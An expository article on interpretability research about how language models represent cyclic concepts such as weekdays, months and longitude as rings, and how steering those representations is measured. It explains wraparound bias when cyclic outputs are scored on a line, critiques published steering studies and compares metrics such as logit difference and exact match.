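# Measuring the effect of steering on cyclic concepts in neural networks

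## Cyclic concepts inside a network and what it means to steer them

A cyclic concept is one whose values repeat after a fixed number of steps, called its period. Days of the week have a period of seven, and months have a period of twelve. In language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, the internal numbers that represent such a concept often form a ring. Researchers can steer a model by changing those numbers while it runs, so that it answers "Saturday" where it would otherwise have answered "Wednesday". To find out whether steering worked, they have to compare the model's answer with the one they wanted. This comparison easily goes wrong for cyclic concepts, because most measures of error treat the values as points on a line. Such a measure puts January and December eleven months apart, although they are next to each other in the calendar.

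### Activations, layers and output probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a stack of layers to predict the next token. Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters that is used in much of the work on this topic, has 32 layers. At every layer and token position, the network holds a vector called the activation, which consists of 4,096 numbers in Mistral. Each layer adds to this vector, partly by using the activations of earlier tokens. The activation at the last token of a question gradually accumulates the information the network uses to produce the answer.

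After the last layer the network converts that activation into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into output probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. For a question about weekdays, the seven day names matter most, and their joint share of the probability depends heavily on the prompt. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured this share in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The day names had a joint probability of 0.739 where a question called for a day, and 0.021 at the end of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Picking the most probable weekday gives an answer in both cases, but in the second case that answer reflects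 only a small part of the model's output distribution.

Steering means changing an activation at some layer and letting the remaining layers run as usual. A simple recipe starts from averages. Take the average activation over many prompts that mention Monday, c_Mon, and the same for Thursday, c_Thu. Then add a fraction t of the difference to the current activation a:

x = a + t · (c_Thu − c_Mon)

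As t grows from 0 to 1, the activation moves along a straight line, so this is linear steering. Ring steering follows a closed curve through all seven averages, the fitted ring. Gupta and colleagues write it as

x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average for the day the prompt names and σ(u) is the point on the curve at position u, with u running from 0 to 1 over one full lap. Their curve passes exactly through the averages at u = 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on. It follows that ring steering all the way to Thursday adds the same vector as linear steering all the way to Thursday. The two methods differ only at the positions between days.

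### How the rings came to light

A single direction in a language model's activations represents weekdays poorly, because moving steadily along it from Monday to Sunday never leads back to Monday. Much earlier work on language models had assumed that each concept corresponds to one such direction, with more of the concept further along. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need two or more dimensions at once.

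Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Two dictionary vectors would be enough to span the plane of a ring, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on it, and the training penalises active vectors. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many similar vectors spread around the ring. To use this tendency in their search, the researchers grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shape.

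Researchers sorted roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by eye. Three stood out as rings: weekdays, months, and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they clustered 65,536 vectors from layer 8 into about 2,700 groups, inspected some 2,000 of them, and again found rings of weekdays and months, but not of years. Mistral's rings also included tokens for "weekend", which fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", which fell between December and January.

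Engels and colleagues also scored the GPT-2 groups automatically, because people picking shapes by eye may select the ones they hope to find. One statistic tests whether the points can be rotated so that their two coordinates are independent, and another measures how many points can fit in a narrow straight band. For a truly two-dimensional shape, no rotation should make the coordinates independent, and the band should hold few of the points. On the combined score, weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th. These ranks are decent evidence that the rings are more than a lucky find, but weaker evidence that rings are a common format, since so few turned up among the thousands of groups.

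The published plots are projections, so the shape they show depends on the directions chosen. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the points vary along them. The ring usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked a kind of intensity that also determined how far points were from the ring's centre. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, and the plots show the planes in which it looks most like a circle.

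A model can have a ring without being able to use it. The same study tested models on 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 and 10, when random guessing would give about 7 and 12. Replacing the position on the ring changed Mistral's and Llama's answers, which is causal evidence that these two models use it.

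### Four quantities that all look like "the day"

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Two days from Monday is", and an experimenter steers the activation at "Monday" towards Thursday. In this experiment, "the day" could refer to at least four things.

| Quantity | In the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value | Monday | The words of the prompt |
| Activation angle | Wherever the activation at "Monday" falls in a chosen plane | The network, and the choice of plane and centre |
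| Requested rotation | Three steps forward, 3/7 of a turn, about 154° | The experimenter |
| Output value | Wednesday without steering, Saturday if the steering works | Everything the network does after the change |

Wednesday is the source value here, the value the prompt would have led to without steering. Saturday is the target value, the one the experimenter wants. Inside the model, the experimenter changes a day other than these two.

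The activation angle is only a rough guide to the concept value. Seven evenly spaced days would lie 51.4° apart, but in one set of prompts Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between neighbouring days of 44.3° to 59.8°. Surrounding text also affects the angle. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. A sideways shift of that size turns the measured angle by about 33°, more than half a day, unless the experimenter moves the centre along with it. Colours are also unevenly spaced in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes hue as a closed loop on which the greens crowd together, so equal differences in hue do not produce equal angles there.

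The requested rotation can also differ from the angle covered. On a fitted ring with one day at every seventh of u, a request for one seventh of a lap always corresponds to one day, whatever the angle. The output value may also respond unevenly to the request. Gupta and colleagues saw it change in steps when steering at an early layer.

A steering score should measure how far the output value is from the target value. The requested rotation and the activation angle measured right after the change are not evidence of an effect, because the experimenter set the rotation and the angle mostly reproduces it. Measuring the angle is still a useful check on the code, and both quantities help explain a failure once it appears in the output.

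The target answer must be chosen with care, because models make mistakes even without steering. In tests by Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B answered Friday when asked for the day five days from Monday, and Saturday for five days from Tuesday. The correct answers are Saturday and Sunday. If steering turned Monday into Tuesday perfectly, the model should answer Saturday to the Monday prompt, and an evaluator who took the target from the calendar would record an error of one day. The model's own unsteered answer to the Tuesday prompt is therefore the fairer target when the aim is to exchange one day for another inside the model. If the aim is correct answers, it seems better to use only prompts that the model gets right for both days.

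### Which concepts are cyclic

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, distinguish concepts that wrap around, such as months and hue, from those with open ends, such as historical years, number lines and maps of part of the globe. The distinction determines how to measure distance. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the distance between calendar dates the shorter way around the year, min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|), and the distance between years as the plain difference, |x − y|.

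A practical test of whether a concept is cyclic is to check for a short path between two values at opposite ends of its numbering. The pairs below are made up for illustration.

| Concept | Test pair | Cyclic? |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Sunday and Monday: one day | Yes, period 7 |
| Months | December and January: one month | Yes, period 12 |
| Clock hours | 23:00 and 01:00: two hours | Yes, period 24 (or 12) |
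| Longitude worldwide | 179° east and 179° west: 2° | Yes, period 360° |
| Longitude within one country | West coast and east coast: the full width | No |
| Calendar years | 1900 and 1999: 99 years | No |
| Hue | Purple and red: neighbours on the colour wheel | Yes, period 360° |

Experimenters must choose between a twelve-hour and a twenty-four-hour clock before scoring clock hours, because eleven in the morning and eleven at night are the same value on the first and as far apart as possible on the second. The wording of the question can also affect whether months form a cycle. "Three months after November" has a cyclic answer, but if the prompt includes the year, November 2025 and November 2026 are different points on a line.

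Longitude is the concept most likely to mislead, because it is cyclic around the whole globe but need not be within a region. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats places in the mainland United States as points in a box from 125° to 66.5° west. That is sound, because the shortest route between two of these places never goes the other way around the globe. Russia extends past the 180° meridian, where the numbers jump from 180° to −180°, so its longitudes have a seam (the place where a cycle is cut so that its values can be numbered on a line). But the country still has two ends, and adding 360° to the negative longitudes removes the jump.

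Longitude is cyclic over the whole globe, but *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reads it out with straight-line probes. Such a probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to known coordinates. In Llama-2-70b, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places worldwide, averaged over latitude and longitude, and 86% for the United States. These scores don't establish that the model stores longitude as a line, because Karkada and colleagues prove, for simple models that learn from word statistics, that a straight-line probe can also recover a coordinate from a cyclic arrangement. The arrangement consists of waves of increasing frequency, which the probe adds up into a slope. For a cyclic concept, that slope has to drop back at the seam, where the approximation is worst. For longitude the seam is the 180° meridian, and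 few inhabited places lie near it, so the error there would hardly change a score averaged over all places.

### Rings without cycles and cycles without rings

The shape of a concept is distinct from the shape of its activations. Karkada and colleagues trace much of the activation geometry to how often words appear together in text. If that frequency depends only on the time between two months, their theory predicts coordinates that are sines and cosines of calendar position, and the two slowest waves form a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere for celestial objects.

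Years follow a similar rule, except that they lie on a line with two ends. The theory again predicts waves, but these do not complete a whole number of turns, so plotting the two slowest against each other gives an open loop. This probably explains why the years of the twentieth century look like a ring in GPT-2's activations. The error in a year is still the distance along the line, so answering 1999 when the correct answer is 1900 is wrong by 99 years, however close the two activations are.

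The reverse case also occurs, but a missing circle in a plot does not establish it. Engels and colleagues saw no circle for the answer day in the two leading components of Mistral's activations at the end of a weekday question. A circle appeared after they subtracted what the starting day and the number of days could explain. A better test compares how well explicit hypotheses about the shape fit the same activations.

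Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built such a test. The researcher first gives each activation a label, for instance a date as a number from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December). A hypothesis is a rule for how far apart two labels should lie. For a line the distance is δ, the difference between the labels. For a circle it is 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), and for a semicircle 2 sin(πδ/2). Two constructed pairs of dates show where the hypotheses disagree:

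| Pair | Line | Semicircle | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June and 15 July | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 15 January and 15 December | 0.92 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

The method then places one point per label so that the distances match the rule, and fits a linear map W from the activations to those points. The score comes from activations that played no part in the fit:

S = Σ (‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

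Here d_ij is the distance the hypothesis predicts between activations x_i and x_j, and both sums run over all pairs. S is the stress, and a lower value means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better in their results.

For calendar dates, the circle scored higher than both the line and the semicircle in all seven models of the researchers' main comparison. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were 2.27 for the circle, 2.15 for the semicircle and 1.85 for the line. For events between 1900 and 2000, the semicircle scored highest in all four models with extra training to follow instructions, which agrees with the open loop that Karkada and colleagues derive. The circle scored highest in two models without that training, but its scores were only 0.88 and 0.84. When the researchers shuffled the labels for dates, destroying any real order, the circle still scored between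 0.81 and 1.00, so those two results are weak evidence that the models represent years as a circle.

Cyclic concepts do not always form a ring in the activations, and the clearest case is the seasons, which are as cyclic as the months. When prompts used the same kind of sentences about people and dates but ended with a line asking who did something in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt fitted four separate clusters best. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the clusters scored 6.85 and the circle 6.52. The geometry makes this small difference more informative. Four equally distant points form a tetrahedron, and no linear map can turn points on a flat ring into one, so the good fit of the clusters means that the four seasons do not all lie in one plane.

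Worldwide longitude appears as part of a sphere. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models tested, even though straight-line probes also succeeded.

The test ranks only the shapes that researchers propose, and the best of them can still fit badly. For clock times, the circle beat the line and the semicircle in all seven models, but its scores were between 1.13 and 1.40, not far above those for shuffled dates. The circle was clear at the time expression itself, but there was no well-ordered shape at the end of the prompt, so an experimenter who steered at the last token would have had no circle to follow. A good fit also does not show that a model uses the shape. When Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the small subspace that their method had found, accuracy fell, while the same noise in random subspaces of similar size had no detectable effect.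 This shows where the information is, but steering experiments are needed to test whether the model uses its circular arrangement.

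## Wraparound bias: what goes wrong when a cycle is scored as a line

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards a month over many prompts, and the model names that month 60% of the time and the months just before and after it 20% of the time each. These figures are invented, but fairly successful steering might look like this. If the months are numbered 1 to 12 and the target is June, the average answer is 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6, which is June. If the target is December, the answers are 11, 12 and 1, and their average is 0.2 × 11 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.6, which falls between September and October, two months the model never named.

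The steering was equally good both times. The average is wrong because the numbering jumps between December and January, so an answer just past the jump gets a number from the other end of the scale. This wraparound bias also affects error scores and correlations, and it can make good steering look like failure.

### The bias of an average

A construction from the statistics of directions makes the bias easy to calculate. Hazra (2026), in *Large Wave Direction Data Modeling Using Wrapped Spatial Gaussian Markov Random Fields*, uses it to model the directions of ocean waves. Let X be the answer on a line that never ends, so that the month after December is 13 and the month before January is 0. The reported answer Y always lies between 1 and 12, so it differs from X by a whole number of cycles:

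Y = X − P · K

Here P is the period and K is the winding number. K is 1 if X has passed the upper end of the numbering, −1 if X has fallen below the lower end, and 0 otherwise. If the answers scatter evenly around a true centre μ, then X averages μ, and taking the average of both sides gives

E[Y] = μ + P × (Pr(X below the lower end) − Pr(X above the upper end))

For the December target this is 12 + 12 × (0 − 0.2) = 9.6, as before. For a January target with the same scatter it is 1 + 12 × (0.2 − 0) = 3.4, a little past March. Values of K other than −1, 0 and 1 hardly matter in practice, and for normally distributed scatter Hazra leaves them out as long as the standard deviation is below a third of a cycle, or four months of the year.

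The bias depends on how many answers cross the boundary between December and January, not on how far past it they land. An answer that overshoots December by one month is scored as month 1 instead of month 13, a shift of twelve months, so the bias affects even very precise steering if the target is at the boundary.

The bias shrinks quickly as the target moves away from the seam. Suppose a model's answers scatter normally around the target longitude with a standard deviation of 10°. For a target of 150° east, about one answer in 700 passes the 180° meridian, and the average is wrong by half a degree. At 160° east the error is 8°. At 170° east, 16% of the answers pass the meridian and the average drops by 57° to 113° east, which moves it from the longitude of New Zealand to that of China.

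### Errors and correlations

Measuring each answer's distance from its target does not remove wraparound bias if the distance is a plain difference of numbers. The table shows several common scores for the constructed example.

| Score on a line | June target | December target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 6 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation of the answers | 0.63 months | 4.32 months |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 months | 2.4 months |
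| Mean squared error | 0.4 | 24.4 |
| Share of answers within one month | 100% | 80% |

Squaring the errors makes the bias much worse, because the 20% of answers that fall in January are scored as eleven months off, and each adds 121 instead of 11. Counting the answers within a tolerance limits the bias, because a January answer counts as only one miss, however large its error.

Most experiments use every month as a target and report one average. With the same scatter throughout, the mean absolute error over all twelve targets is 0.73 months, when the true figure is 0.4. More generally, take answers that are always d steps from their target, counting the shorter way round. On the line, P − d of the targets show an error of d, and the other d targets show an error of P − d. The average is

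2d(P − d) / P

Scoring months on a line nearly doubles the smallest errors but leaves the largest unchanged. An error of one month counts as 1.83 on average, while an error of six months counts as 6. This makes good and bad steering methods look more alike. A method that is always six months off is six times as wrong as one that is always one month off, but its average error on the line is only 3.3 times as large.

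Some experimenters increase the strength of an edit step by step, rather than aiming at a target, and check whether the output rises with it, often using Spearman's rank correlation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that this method replaces both sets of values with their ranks and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the output always rises with the edit and −1 if it always falls.

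In a constructed case, an edit of growing strength moves the answer round the year in twelve equal steps, and the model obeys perfectly. The first answer is July, the next is August, and the last is June. The outputs are 7 to 12 and then 1 to 6, so each differs from the rank of its edit by six places. With n = 12 pairs, and D for the difference in rank,

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 432 / 1,716 = −0.51

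Anyone who saw only this number would conclude that the edit has a moderate effect in the wrong direction. The same perfect steering scores 1 if the sweep starts in January, 0.54 if it starts in February and −0.13 if it starts in April. Averaged over all twelve starting months, the correlation is exactly zero, because each edit strength is then paired once with every month. A model that ignores the edit and answers at random would also be expected to score zero.

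Rank correlation doesn't correct wraparound bias, because ranking still puts the values in a linear order. Converting to ranks limits the influence of a few extreme values, but wraparound bias arises even when no values are extreme.

### Moving the seam

A simple way to check for wraparound bias is to cut the cycle at a different point and recompute the score. If the numbering starts in July, December becomes month 6 and June becomes month 12. In the constructed example, the mean absolute error is then 0.4 for the December target and 2.4 for the June target, the reverse of the earlier result. The model and its answers are the same as before, so a sound score would not have changed.

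The check consists of shifting the numbers of the targets and the answers by the same amount, wrapping them back into one cycle, and recomputing the score. With weekdays or months, it is easy to try every possible seam. Numbering the months from 0 to 11 instead of 1 to 12 does not move the seam, which is still between December and January.

The check can also miss the bias if it uses only an overall average. In the example, the mean absolute error over all twelve targets is 0.73 months wherever the seam lies, because moving the seam only shifts the extra error to another pair of months. A correlation averaged over sweeps from every starting month also stays the same. The experimenter should therefore look at each target or sweep separately. A score that passes the check may still be poor for other reasons. Exact match, for example, does not depend on the seam, but it treats a miss by one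 month the same as a miss by six.

*OneCanvas* (2026) introduces a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes, and runs a version of this check on it. The model places parts of a scene on a panorama and numbers their positions by longitude, so the panorama has a seam. The test kept two objects and the correct answer fixed and turned the panorama until the seam fell between the objects. For objects 15° apart, the mean error in the model's estimate of their distance rose from 0.14 to 1.23 metres. At 30° it rose from 0.15 to 0.50 metres, and at 170° only from 0.69 to 0.71. The fault here is in the model's input, not in a score, but it follows the same pattern, with the most harm to close neighbours and almost none to things that are nearly opposite each other.

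### A steering study that scored longitude as a line

The clearest published case of steering a cyclic output but scoring it on a line is *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). The paper tests whether pushing an activation steadily in one direction makes a model give steadily larger numbers, using six numeric properties of well-known people and places, including birth year, elevation, population and longitude.

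For each property, they took 1,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model questions such as "What is the longitude of Cambridge?" They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the model's numerical answers. For 100 other entities, they multiplied such a direction by a factor that rose in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive, added the result to the activations around the entity's name, and recorded the model's answer at each step. The score was the Spearman correlation between this factor and the answer.

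The results below are for Llama 2 13B. The probe fit is R², the share of variance in the model's unedited answers that the regression predicted.

| Property | Probe fit (R²) | Steering score (Spearman) | Seam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 | No |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 | No |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 | No |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 | Yes, at ±180° |

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that steering scores are low for longitude and population because the model encodes these properties less well. Their probe results give this little support. The regression predicted longitude as well as it predicted population and far better than elevation, yet elevation was among the easiest properties to steer. R² and Spearman scores are not strictly comparable, since R² depends on the actual values and a few very high places could lower it, while Spearman depends only on order. Still, if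 the model encoded longitude weakly, the probe should have fit it poorly, and an R² of 0.79 is not obviously weak.

In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that longitude is not monotonic because it wraps around at ±180°, but they include it because it is "locally monotonic almost everywhere". That is true, but it would be a sufficient reason only if the edits were small. The edits covered the whole range that the training entities spanned along each direction, so in principle they could move an answer a long way around the globe.

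In an idealised calculation, the seam could explain the whole gap of 0.29 between birth year and longitude. If the answer climbs through 80 different longitudes in perfect order and only the last four lie beyond the 180° meridian, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. Four such steps in every sweep would be enough, and so would about one sweep in five with half its steps beyond the seam.

The answers probably did not reach the seam that often, though. Ten randomly chosen longitudes from the study run from 92° west to 127° east, so the closest is 53° from the 180° meridian. The regression learned its directions from places like these, and a strong push towards larger numbers would more likely end in Japan or Australia than in the middle of the Pacific. Population has no seam and still scored 0.19 below birth year, which is another reason for doubt.

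Strong edits can also put a model's answers out of order when the concept has no seam. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed Karl Popper's birth year downwards along one direction, the model's answer fell from 1883 to 1619 and then rose to 1888. The seam probably explains a small part of longitude's low score, but the published numbers do not rule out a larger share.

The 0.55 itself is also somewhat doubtful. When comparing intended effects with side effects, the study gives a mean intended effect of 0.85 ± 0.07 for the same model. If 0.07 is the standard deviation across properties, none of the properties can have scored 0.55.

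The code is public, so a reanalysis could settle most of this. The first step would be to count the sweeps in which successive answers jump by more than 180°. If there are almost none, wraparound does not explain the low score. Otherwise, the analyst could unwrap each sweep by adding or subtracting 360° after every such jump, then recompute the correlation. A rise to about 0.8 would remove most of the evidence for weaker encoding. However, unwrapping needs a control because it turns a series of random answers into a random walk, which can correlate strongly with anything that rises steadily. Running the same procedure on edits along random directions would show how large that effect is.

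Latitude is a good comparison because it covers the same kinds of places, has a similar probe fit (0.82) and has no seam. The way the code reads answers such as "71° W" is also worth checking. If it drops the "W", the scale folds at Greenwich, and many more well-known places lie near Greenwich than near the 180° meridian.

Rescoring cannot fix everything, because the regression used to find the steering directions also treated longitude as a plain number. If the model arranges places on a ring or a sphere, a direction fitted this way may steer poorly, and the low score would then partly reflect a real weakness in the steering method.

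### Other longitude scores

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, dealt with the seam when fitting their probes. They pointed out that squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as different places, so they trained a second set of probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface instead. They then used each probe to push the activations of city names closer to the city's true position in two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier to predict the city's country from the model's last layer. This outcome has no seam because countries have no numerical order.

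With DeBERTa-v2, the probes trained on surface distance raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than those trained on squared error. With GPT-Neo, the final gain was about the same for both, but the surface-distance probes produced a larger gain when the edits were small. The improvement may not come from handling the wraparound, because surface distance also accounts for degrees of longitude narrowing towards the poles and does not square large errors.

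A seam can affect the steering itself. One edit in the study moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The shorter way is 162° east across the Pacific, but on a line of longitudes the way is 198° west, across Asia and Africa, and a probe fitted with squared error pushes in that longer direction. The edit raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and its neighbours, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

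Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probes by minimizing squared error in the raw coordinates, then scored the world map with R² and Spearman correlation, each averaged over latitude and longitude. For longitude, both scores treat points just either side of the 180° meridian as far apart. They also report a proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is. This has the same problem if the distances come from raw coordinates. For example, if a Fijian town's predicted position fell just across the 180° meridian from its true location, the prediction would count as further from the town than almost anywhere else on Earth.

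The effect on their results is probably small. Few places lie near the meridian, and the more flexible probes the researchers also tried provide some further evidence. A flexible probe can learn a sudden drop at the seam, which a straight-line probe cannot. In the three Llama-2 models, switching to the flexible probe raised R² by 0.015 to 0.020 for the world and by up to 0.020 for the United States, where there is no seam to learn. If the seam were lowering the world scores much, the switch should have raised them clearly more than the United States scores.

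A much larger concern about these scores is unrelated to cycles. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the spelling of the names alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for places in the world and in the United States. The probes still recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained, so the activations hold geographical information beyond the names.

Gurnee and Tegmark's study also has no longitude steering result to correct, since it is mainly about reading information out of activations. In their one intervention over a range of values, they varied the activation of a neuron related to time and tracked the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. Their only intervention on neurons related to space was to switch them off and record where the model's predictions became worse.

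The seam disappears if the probe predicts a position in three-dimensional space, because neighbouring towns on either side of the 180° meridian have almost the same three coordinates. The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* uses such a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gurnee and Tegmark's places, leaving out those whose country the model got wrong. The predicted points were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured straight through the Earth.

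In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) moved the seam instead. They worked with embeddings, vectors that a model outputs for a whole piece of text, and ranked cities along an axis drawn between a few example cities. They divided the globe into three stretches and numbered the cities in sequence within each. One stretch ran east from Tokyo to Manhattan, across the 180° meridian. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The stretch from Tokyo to Manhattan scored highest, at τ = 0.848, compared with 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo.

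Feuerstein and colleagues take this as a hint that the model represents longitude as a circle. It is at least good evidence that the order of cities continues across the meridian. Few large cities lie in the Pacific, so the cities in this stretch fall mostly into two groups, one on each side, but separating two equal groups without ordering the cities within them would give a τ of only about 0.5. However, a good order along part of the globe does not establish that the representation closes into a loop.

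Steering studies of months and weekdays can avoid the problem by not turning the answers into numbers. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) steers months, hours and weekdays to each possible target and reports the average output probabilities for each target.

### When a line is good enough

A linear score is harmless if the targets and the answers both stay well away from the seam. Hazra gives the same condition for wave directions, namely that the angles lie close to a single value and away from the ends of the scale. In the longitude example above, the bias was negligible at three standard deviations from the seam. In Modell's data, which cover the mainland United States, the seam is 55° beyond the nearest edge, so wraparound does not distort an R² for longitude.

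A steering experiment on the same places would need one more check, because a steered model can give any longitude on Earth, regardless of the prompt's subject. Modell steers only release years and scores the probability that the answer falls within two years of the target. That works for years, but a similar window for months would have to wrap around, or it would miss January answers when the target is December, as in the last row of the first table.

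Experiments on weekdays and months can rarely avoid the seam. Two of the seven days always border it, wherever it lies, and experiments normally use all seven as targets. The usual remedy is to measure each error the shorter way round, which amounts to giving each target its own seam on the opposite side of the cycle. *Analyzing directional errors in spatial orientation using nonparametric circular regression* (Francisco-Fernández and Meilán-Vila, 2026) does this for 679 trials in which people walked an indoor route and then indicated the direction of a target. It records each error as an angle between −180° and 180°, keeping the sign so that a consistent bias to one side remains visible.

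Even so, they do not average these errors as ordinary numbers, and they call standard linear regression inappropriate for them. A signed error still jumps from +6 to −6 months at the point opposite the target, and answers land near that point when steering fails badly. Suppose the target is June, and half the answers are January and half are November. The signed errors are −5 and +5 months, so their plain average is zero, the same as if every answer had been June, even though the answers centre on December.

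## Exact match, logit difference and angular error

Several experiments on weekdays and months avoid wraparound bias by scoring the values as unrelated names. But these scores do not depend on the order of the values, so they cannot measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one.

### Scores that compare names

The logit difference compares the target value with the source value:

LD = z_target − z_source = ln(p_target / p_source)

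The two forms are equal because the sum over the vocabulary cancels in the ratio. At 0 the two answers are equally probable, and at 2.3 the target is ten times as probable as the source. The score is useful because it detects edits that shift some probability towards the target without yet changing the model's answer. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it to benchmark methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They follow a recommendation based on earlier experiments, and they concede that no metric is perfect.

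Exact-match accuracy is the share of trials in which the model's most probable answer is the target. In a version called interchange intervention accuracy, the target comes from a causal model, a small explicit program that the network is hypothesized to implement. For weekday questions, the program could add the number to the day. An interchange intervention copies part of an activation from the network's run on one prompt into its run on another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these interventions that have the same effect on the network as on the causal model.

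For instance, the first prompt might ask for two days from Monday and the second for five days from Thursday. If the copied part carries only the day, the program predicts Thursday plus two, which is Saturday. If it carries the finished answer, the output should be Tuesday. The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of prompts and calculates the proportion for which the network gives the predicted answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this proportion to measure how faithfully a causal model describes a network.

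The score depends on which pairs go into the average. If the experimenter draws the prompts at random, one pair in seven names the same day twice. An edit with no effect then scores 1/7 on a model that answers correctly, the same as guessing. If every pair names two different days, an edit with no effect scores 0, while guessing still scores 1/7.

Neither exact match nor logit difference measures how far a wrong answer is from the target. In a constructed example, the source value is Wednesday and the target value is Saturday.

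| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Saturday | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of Wednesday | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Most probable answer | Friday (0.60) | Tuesday (0.60) |
| Exact match | No | No |
| Logit difference | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Distance from the target | 1 day | 3 days |

Neither edit makes the model answer Saturday, even though a logit difference of 2.3 suggests success. The score compares only two of the seven days, so it doesn't show whether a third day has the highest logit.

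Exact match and logit difference have no seam where the week restarts, and they ignore the distance between days, because reordering the names of the days doesn't change either score. Seven names have 5,040 possible orders. A few of these only move the seam, but most separate neighbouring days. A score that respects distance around the week can keep its value only under the 14 reorderings that rotate or reverse the week.

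### Moving the day on the ring

Engels and colleagues used the logit difference in the experiments showing that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their rings. The prompts were the 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions described earlier, and each edit changed the activation at the starting day or month.

To find the ring in a given layer, the researchers reduced the activations at that token to their five leading principal components. They then fitted a circular probe, a linear map from these five numbers to two, by least squares. The probe should place each day α as close as possible to its position on a unit circle:

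circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]

Restricting the probe to five components guards against overfitting, a real danger with 49 prompts and 4,096 dimensions.

The edit moves the activation to the point for another day, α′, and sets everything else to its average over all prompts:

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation, W projects onto the five components, P is the probe, and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which maps a point on the circle back into the five components. The paper prints the last term as x̄ alone, which evidently stands for the position of x̄ in the plane of the circle.

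The edit needs only the name of the new day, and nothing in x* comes from a run on another prompt. It therefore tests whether an ideal point on a circle is enough for the model to compute with. Averaging out the other dimensions removes any second copy of the original day that the model might otherwise use. The number of days to add is still available at its own, earlier token.

Swapping each day for the six others gave 49 × 6 = 294 trials, and swapping each month for the eleven others gave 144 × 11 = 1,584. The researchers compared the circle edit with three alternatives. The first replaced only the five leading components of the activation with those from a run on the new day. The second replaced the whole activation with the one from that run, as an upper bound. The third replaced the whole activation with the average.

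The score was the average logit difference, but calculated as the original answer's logit minus the target's, so negative values mean success. In early layers, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks, and it usually worked better than replacing the five components. The effect shrank around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token, because edits at the day's own token have little effect after that.

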